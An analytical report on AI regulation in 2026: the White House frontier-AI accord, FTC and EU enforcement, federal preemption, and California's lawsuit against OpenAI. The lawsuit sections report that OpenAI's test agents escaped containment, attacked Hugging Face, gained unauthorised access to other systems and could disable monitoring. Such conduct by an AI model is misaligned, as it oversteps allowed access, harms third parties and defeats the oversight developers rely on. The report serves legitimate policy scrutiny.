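Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" on 29 September, after a meeting with Trump (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The commitment is also known as the White House Accord. The White House issued an executive order on "super intelligence" the same day. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

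Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) lists four layers: controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The companies promised to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, and to give oversight staff enough authority to keep models from hacking other systems. Outside assessors are to evaluate these arrangements, and an independent committee of each company's board is to review internal progress reports.

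The tech leaders' AI pledge is not legally enforceable, although its text leaves open turning its measures into laws or regulations, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*. Trump called it "morally binding" and said of the companies, "They're going to police themselves." He explained that outsiders would find it very hard to examine such complex models. That explanation is hard to reconcile with his June order, which put the NSA in charge of measuring what those models can do.

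The companies also helped to write the standard. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, circulated a draft before the meeting, according to reporting that Duball cites in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. An OpenAI executive, Chris Lehane, said afterwards that the signatories would have to make their commitments more specific. The accord therefore has the same main weakness as California's SB 53, which is that developers decide what they must do, and it lacks SB 53's penalties.

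The accord improves in one respect on the White House commitments of 2023, which included no way to check compliance. On 3 December, the chairs of the administration's AI task force and company leaders agreed to set deadlines for the accord's four main goals. The companies are to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). This deadline falls a full year before Illinois's audit duty begins, and a failure to meet it should be easy to notice if the companies announce their auditors.

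Checking that a company has hired an auditor is much easier than checking the quality of the audit. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a professional auditor, argues that the accord needs rules for auditors, partly because auditors who do the work properly can otherwise lose business to those who don't. The evidence from Gujarat, where the factories all had auditors, supports this argument.

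Auditors also depend on what employees feel able to tell them. Three days after the signing, Duball described a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of the three said they had been the company's contact for METR and Redwood Research in reviews of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. Even if OpenAI was right, its remaining staff may now be more careful about what they tell an auditor.

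### What the Federal Trade Commission is investigating

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It opened the investigation in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). Capelouto and Gold (2026) report in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that this was before an unreleased OpenAI model went rogue, so the model's attack on Hugging Face doesn't seem to have been the original reason for the investigation.

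The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts under its power over unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. Catastrophic risk is not part of either test. The FTC can investigate whether a developer misled customers about its safeguards, but it would find it harder to act against a dangerous internal experiment that affected no consumers.

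On 14 October, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena, each more than 50 pages long. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the demands cover security incidents, safeguarding practices, marketing materials and privacy policies. The marketing materials matter because a deception case involves comparing what a company told its customers with what it knew.

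Twelve days later the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, on the day the company was pitching its shares to investors. According to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026), people at other AI companies also received demands, but the agency named none of them. Anthropic had told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design. It had also warned that it would probably keep attracting a disproportionate share of government scrutiny.

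An FTC investigation does not establish that a company broke the law, and the FTC has not always brought a case after one. It sent OpenAI a long demand for documents in July 2023 and had brought no public case as a result more than two years later. For a first offence under this law, the FTC usually obtains an order requiring the company to change a practice, and can seek large civil penalties only if the company later breaks the order.

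The FTC also plans to send demands to outside AI organisations, including METR, which could have a larger effect than the report of a penalty would. METR has seen evidence which Anthropic removed from its published assessment, so a subpoena could give that evidence to officials who don't depend on Anthropic for access. The public probably wouldn't see it, because most material the FTC obtains this way is confidential by law. But developers may give evaluators less access if they expect the evaluators' notes to end up with the government.

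The FTC could also give the White House Accord some legal force. For years it has brought cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary privacy programmes. A developer that advertised its compliance with the accord but never hired an auditor might face the same kind of case. But the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, the White House body that apparently oversees the accord. If so, he would decide whether to bring cases against companies over a scheme that he helps run with them.

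In October, after what it called Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems, that body announced its own mandate requiring the whole industry to report incidents to the government immediately and to fix them. It is unclear what law would let it penalise a company that refused.

### The AI Office's first four months

Because the European Commission's AI Office starts with informal technical discussions, much of its enforcement since its powers began in August may not be public. The number of announced cases would be a poor measure of what it has asked companies to do.

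The Commission's record on online platforms suggests how long a formal case might take. It opened its first proceedings under the Digital Services Act in December 2023, against the social network X, about four months after the largest platforms' duties began. It fined X €120 million two years later, in December 2025. At that pace, a case opened against an AI developer today would end in late 2028.

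The Office could act faster by using its emergency power to keep a model off the market. Such an order would be the closest European equivalent to the withdrawal of Anthropic's models, but it would have to meet a stated legal test, and a court could review it.

### Speed, expertise, independence and openness

The Commerce Department acted fastest and least openly. It removed two models before there was a public standard for doing so, while the FTC took months to demand documents. Speed matters if a released model is really dangerous, because an investigation that ends in 2028 cannot protect anyone in 2026. Even under export controls, a regulator could act first and publish its reasons within a few days, much as a court can grant a temporary order before hearing the full case.

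Expertise is unevenly distributed among the regulators. The NSA knows a great deal about hacking, but its process under the June order measures only cyber ability. The FTC has experienced investigators and lawyers who can examine marketing claims with little knowledge of neural networks, but it would need outside help to judge whether a safeguard was technically adequate. The AI Office has the broadest remit over models and the power to test them directly, though using that power depends on whether it can hire enough people.

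None of the American actions was clearly independent of the White House. The June order came from the president, the Commerce Department reports to him, and the FTC's chair sits on his task force. An earlier FTC case shows that White House policy can change how the law is enforced. In 2024 the agency acted against Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write fake product reviews. In December 2025 it cancelled the resulting order, citing the administration's AI policy, although the legal text on deceptive practices had not changed.

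The AI Office is independent of American politics but is part of the Commission, which also negotiates over trade and wants a European AI industry. The Office must let a company answer, and EU courts can review its decisions. These procedures slow the Office down, but their advantage is that they make it harder to use the Office against a company that has merely annoyed someone powerful.

### Can Washington displace state law?

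The three state frontier laws matter more because federal action is so informal, and the administration would like to limit such laws. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides a conflicting state one (preemption). Congress can state in a statute that it preempts state law, or a court can find that the federal and state laws cannot operate together. A president cannot repeal a state statute by executive order, and a voluntary accord does not override state law.

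Supporters of preemption reasonably argue that without it, the strictest state can effectively set the rule for the whole country, which its voters have no mandate to do. They add that complying with fifty different laws would be hardest for smaller companies. The opponents' best answer is that there is no federal safety law to replace the state ones. Preemption without a replacement would leave developers bound by little more than the promises they signed in September.

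Federal attempts to block state AI laws have not yet produced a statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. These suits need an existing legal ground, such as a claim that the state law unlawfully burdens interstate trade. The Supreme Court made that claim harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California pork law that mostly affected farmers in other states.

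At the end of September 2026 Congress was still at an impasse, according to Duball. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". Trump continued to oppose federal legislation, even though he wanted to displace state law and a federal statute is the surest way to do that. The three state frontier laws therefore still stand.

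On 24 September, a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general asked congressional leaders to regulate the AI industry immediately. They want development at an "intentional pace", safety and transparency by design, and continued state oversight (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026). Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, added that the federal law must not preempt state regulation and should give state attorneys general full authority to enforce it.

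The demand for enforcement authority may be the most useful part of the appeal. If only federal agencies could enforce a new law, a president who preferred self-policing could leave it unused. Attorneys general in most states are elected separately and don't answer to the president, so at least some would probably be willing to sue. But they also have political ambitions, and a developer could face dozens of them at once with different readings of the same rule. Congress could reduce that problem by having a federal agency write the detailed rules and letting the states help enforce them.

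Meanwhile, states can use their existing laws. A week after the letter, California's attorney general served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena over the attack on Hugging Face.

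## California's case against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, experimental AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data. Nobody had told them to attack another company. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI.

The public first learned of the attack on 16 July, when Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a breach. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. According to the California Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

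### Why SB 53 required no report

SB 53 requires developers to report only "critical safety incidents", and the state said the attack was not one, Pho reports. The attack has to fit one of the definition's four parts:

1. **Access to a model's weights.** There is no public sign that anyone stole or altered OpenAI's weights in the attack, and this part applies only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
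2. **Harm from a catastrophic risk.** The attack resembles two kinds of conduct on SB 53's list, because it was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and the models had evaded their developer's control. But nothing reported about it comes near the law's minimum for casualties or damage.
3. **Loss of control.** OpenAI clearly lost control of its agents, but this part again requires death or bodily injury.
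4. **Deception of the developer.** This part requires no injury, but it covers only deception that gets around the developer's controls or monitoring, shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

Only the fourth part leaves much room for argument. It is also the only part with an exclusion for testing, which covers tests designed to provoke deception. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* goes too far in reporting that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

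A better reason for the state's conclusion is that breaking through a barrier is not necessarily deceptive. A burglar who forces a window defeats a security measure without lying to anyone. It would be harder to argue that the attack showed no increase in catastrophic risk, since the agents attacked a real company for about two and a half days. But the fourth part covers an incident only if it meets every condition, so a lack of deception would be enough to exclude this one.

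SB 53's 15-day deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer with poor monitoring may have nothing to report for some time. The public would have learned little from a report anyway. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that incident reports are exempt from the state's public records act, although officials may share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government.

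According to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, California lawmakers weakened the bill so that developers would have to report hacking incidents only if they caused physical harm. New York's bill at the time also required reports of incidents that had only the potential for serious harm, but New York has since adopted definitions close to California's.

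### Two calls to change the law

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong but did not consider the work finished. By September he had concluded that choosing it over his earlier bill, SB 1047, was a mistake. In the meantime, more incidents had come to light, none of them covered by SB 53. The San Francisco news site Mission Local lists cases in which AI systems at Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Reuters had also linked OpenAI to agents that hijacked a German website in May.

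SB 1047 might have covered the attack. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The bill gave developers 72 hours to report such an incident to the attorney general. OpenAI could have disputed whether the attack increased that risk, but it would have found the incident much harder to dismiss at the outset.

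In August, OpenAI proposed extending SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, which would bind rivals that have disclosed less. On its own, this change would probably leave the Hugging Face attack outside the law's definition of a critical safety incident, because nobody was injured. A more effective amendment would require developers to report any serious intrusion by their models into someone else's systems.

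### What OpenAI agreed to in 2025

Bonta already had some authority over OpenAI because it began as a nonprofit. State attorneys general supervise charities to make sure their assets serve their charitable purpose. When OpenAI wanted to restructure its business to raise money more easily, it needed to satisfy the attorneys general of California, where it is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated.

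In September 2025, after the deaths of young people who had used ChatGPT, both attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board. They told it that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that their offices would enforce this, according to the legal news service MLex. The restructuring went ahead the following month, after OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with Bonta and accepted similar terms in Delaware. The main safety terms were:

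- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps control of the business, OpenAI Group, which is a public benefit corporation.
- On questions of safety and security, the Group's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not its shareholders' profits.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and can halt the release of a model.
- OpenAI must continue its efforts to reduce the risks of its AI to teenagers and others.

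These terms mostly govern who decides and what they may consider, and they set no standard for how secure a test environment must be. The committee's strongest power is to stop a release, but the Hugging Face attack happened during testing. The committee could presumably have required better monitoring of tests, but it isn't publicly known whether anyone had told it about earlier escapes.

The committee is also part of OpenAI, so it cannot provide external accountability. Bonta can provide it because he is a party to the memorandum and OpenAI cannot dismiss him. His suit names both the Foundation and the Group as defendants, but its caption cites other laws, not the memorandum.

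### From a letter to a lawsuit

Fifteen state attorneys general wrote a joint letter about the attack. Such a letter cannot force a company to do anything, but it can give the company reason to expect a lawsuit, and a company that expects a lawsuit has to preserve relevant records.

California opened a formal investigation in September. On September 30, Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information that the state can make before suing. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says his office was also monitoring whether the rest of the industry was complying with state law.

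OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and ended the pause on 1 October, the day after the subpoena, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint. The state alleges OpenAI then "failed to substantially comply" with the subpoena.

When a company resists a subpoena, the attorney general can ask a judge to enforce it. Bonta instead sued OpenAI on 16 November, less than seven weeks after serving the subpoena. The lawsuit lets the state use the court's stronger powers to compel evidence, and a judge can penalise either side for withholding it. But OpenAI can first ask the judge to dismiss the case, which could delay the process by months.

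### What the state alleges

No court has ruled on any of the allegations. Bonta makes them "based on information and belief", a standard phrase meaning that the state believes them but does not claim first-hand knowledge.

California mainly alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state objects that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards during experiments. OpenAI has a good reason to do so, because a test with the safeguards on would not show how dangerous a model could be without them. The company gave this explanation in July, according to KQED. The state's argument about containment and monitoring is therefore stronger, since both matter more when a model's own safeguards are off.

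Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI gave assurances that:

- it had appropriate safeguards throughout development
- it monitored its models robustly
- its test environments were secure enough to prevent a model from breaking out and causing damage
- it ran its experiments under strict control and with constant oversight

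The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. The claim of "constant oversight" would be hard to defend if OpenAI either knew about the danger and ignored it or monitored its agents too weakly to notice it.

OpenAI could argue that some of these statements are too vague to mislead anyone. It could also point to its own disclosures, such as a February system card in which it acknowledged that it reviewed its staff's use of a new model only afterwards. But that disclosure concerned ordinary internal use, not hacking tests, and the state could cite it as evidence that OpenAI already knew its monitoring had gaps.

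The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies. According to Headwaters Wire, one of these is the Preparedness Framework, which the state says called for continuous, robust monitoring. If a court agrees, OpenAI's breach of a voluntary safety document will have helped establish that it broke the law.

OpenAI allegedly admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

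The number alone does not show how dangerous the tests were, because OpenAI may have run very many tests and some of the incidents may have been trivial. But the state says others were serious. It alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked or gained unauthorised access to code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases of health information. It also alleges that agents compromised OpenAI's own internal systems.

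The state says OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and instead answered the subpoenas with public material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation that OpenAI repeatedly obstructed the investigation. A court may see the disagreement as an ordinary dispute over how much a subpoena covers. OpenAI might have had good reasons to redact some details, since an account of how its agents broke into other systems could help criminals.

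### Unfair competition and public nuisance

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice counts as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, so the state need not prove that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone or that a particular customer relied on its statements.

California's Unfair Competition Law is useful when an AI system does something its owner never instructed it to do, because the state can focus on how the company ran and described its tests. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that the same intrusion by a foreign state would probably be a crime under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But that statute generally requires intentional or knowing conduct, which would be hard to prove against OpenAI.

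The second legal basis, public nuisance, requires interference with a right of the whole public, so one attack on one company might not qualify. The state therefore stresses the continuing danger to any computer connected to the internet, including those that run power grids, hospitals and banks.

California courts have accepted broad nuisance claims before. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeal court upheld a finding that paint makers had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. The state's claim that OpenAI acted "knowingly" fits this precedent. OpenAI also had a stronger connection to the danger than many nuisance defendants, because it was running the agents itself. Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected the nuisance claim over opioids partly because the maker had no control over the drugs after selling them.

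OpenAI could reply that it has since fixed the problem. The state would then have to show that OpenAI's tests still endanger the public, which is one reason the other incidents matter so much.

### What the state wants a judge to order

The state is seeking civil penalties, any profits that OpenAI made from the alleged misconduct, an injunction, and an order to end the alleged nuisance. Profits from a test of unreleased models would be hard to calculate. The injunction could have the largest effect because a judge could, for instance, require OpenAI to meet a monitoring standard that the company could not amend.

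The civil penalties are $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, according to Headwaters Wire, so the total will depend mainly on how many violations a court counts. If it treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But it might instead count misleading statements. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 communications.

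### Does the case rely on SB 53?

*California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) mentions the Unfair Competition Law, and Boone describes the suit's nuisance claim. News reports do not list SB 53 among the legal grounds, and it does not appear in the caption.

The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law lets it treat a breach of almost any other statute as an unlawful business practice. But a breach of SB 53 may be hard to prove. OpenAI had no duty to report the attack if the state was right about the threshold. Breaking the Preparedness Framework might not violate SB 53 either, because a different document now serves as OpenAI's framework under that law. The state has a better chance with SB 53's ban on misleading statements, although that ban has a good-faith exception.

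The older laws avoid all three problems. They require no physical injury, they can apply to a safety promise wherever a company publishes it, and they let a judge order changes in how the company tests its models. SB 53 provides a civil penalty but doesn't expressly authorize anyone to seek such an order.

OpenAI could argue that California's legislature has already decided what frontier developers owe the public, and that a court should not add to those duties. But the California Supreme Court held in *Cel-Tech* (1999) that another statute blocks an unfair competition claim only if it permits the conduct or bars the claim. SB 53 didn't require a report, but that alone does not permit the conduct or bar the claim.

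General law also has disadvantages. Before the attack, OpenAI could not have looked up how much monitoring the Unfair Competition Law required for a hacking test. A judge will have to decide that afterwards, and a settlement could leave other developers without an answer. SB 53 at least specifies in advance what developers must publish and when they must report.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's main objection is that the suit singles it out for an industry-wide problem. Boone reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri also said the company had responded to the attack by publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening its safeguards, and creating a framework to identify agents that depart from their instructions or goals. Pusateri said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to, a claim that contradicts the accusation of obstruction.

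The problem appears to be common. Anthropic and Meta have had incidents too, and according to Johnson, METR told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, or on written instructions to restrain them. But a company can't usually defend a misleading statement by showing that its competitors have the same safety problem. The comparison with competitors is more persuasive as a criticism of enforcement policy, since it would be unfair to sue only the developer whose failure became public.

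The lawsuit could also make companies more secretive. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had disclosed containment failures, according to KQED. If OpenAI's disclosures lead mainly to lawsuits, other developers may decide it is safer to disclose nothing. Bonta can answer that he is suing partly because OpenAI disclosed too little. But OpenAI could hardly have kept the whole incident secret, because the victim had already announced the breach.

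The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Bonta's newsletter of 22 November, in which he repeated that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety". OpenAI is not publicly known to have formally answered the complaint. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so an answer may not be due before mid-December.

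### What came to light, and how

| Date in 2026 | What the public learned | How |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Someone had breached Hugging Face's systems | The victim announced it |
| 21 July | OpenAI's models had carried out the attack | OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily |
| Late August | Outside researchers' findings about the attack | OpenAI let in METR and Redwood Research |
| Early September | OpenAI's agents had reportedly hijacked a German website in May | Reuters |
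| Early October | OpenAI's internal agents could disable monitoring | OpenAI published it |
| 16 November | OpenAI had allegedly lost control of agents more than 80 times | The state's complaint |

None of this came from an incident report under SB 53. OpenAI may have filed reports about other incidents, but the public would not know. The October disclosure could be relevant to SB 53's fourth category if an agent used deception to disable monitoring during ordinary work, but the statement that agents "were able" to do so may describe only what they could do in a test.

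Much of what was already public about the attack came from voluntary disclosure. The total number of incidents emerged only through a state investigation backed by a subpoena, and the state says it still lacks details of many of them. The lawsuit may reveal those details for OpenAI, but no comparable total is public for any other developer.
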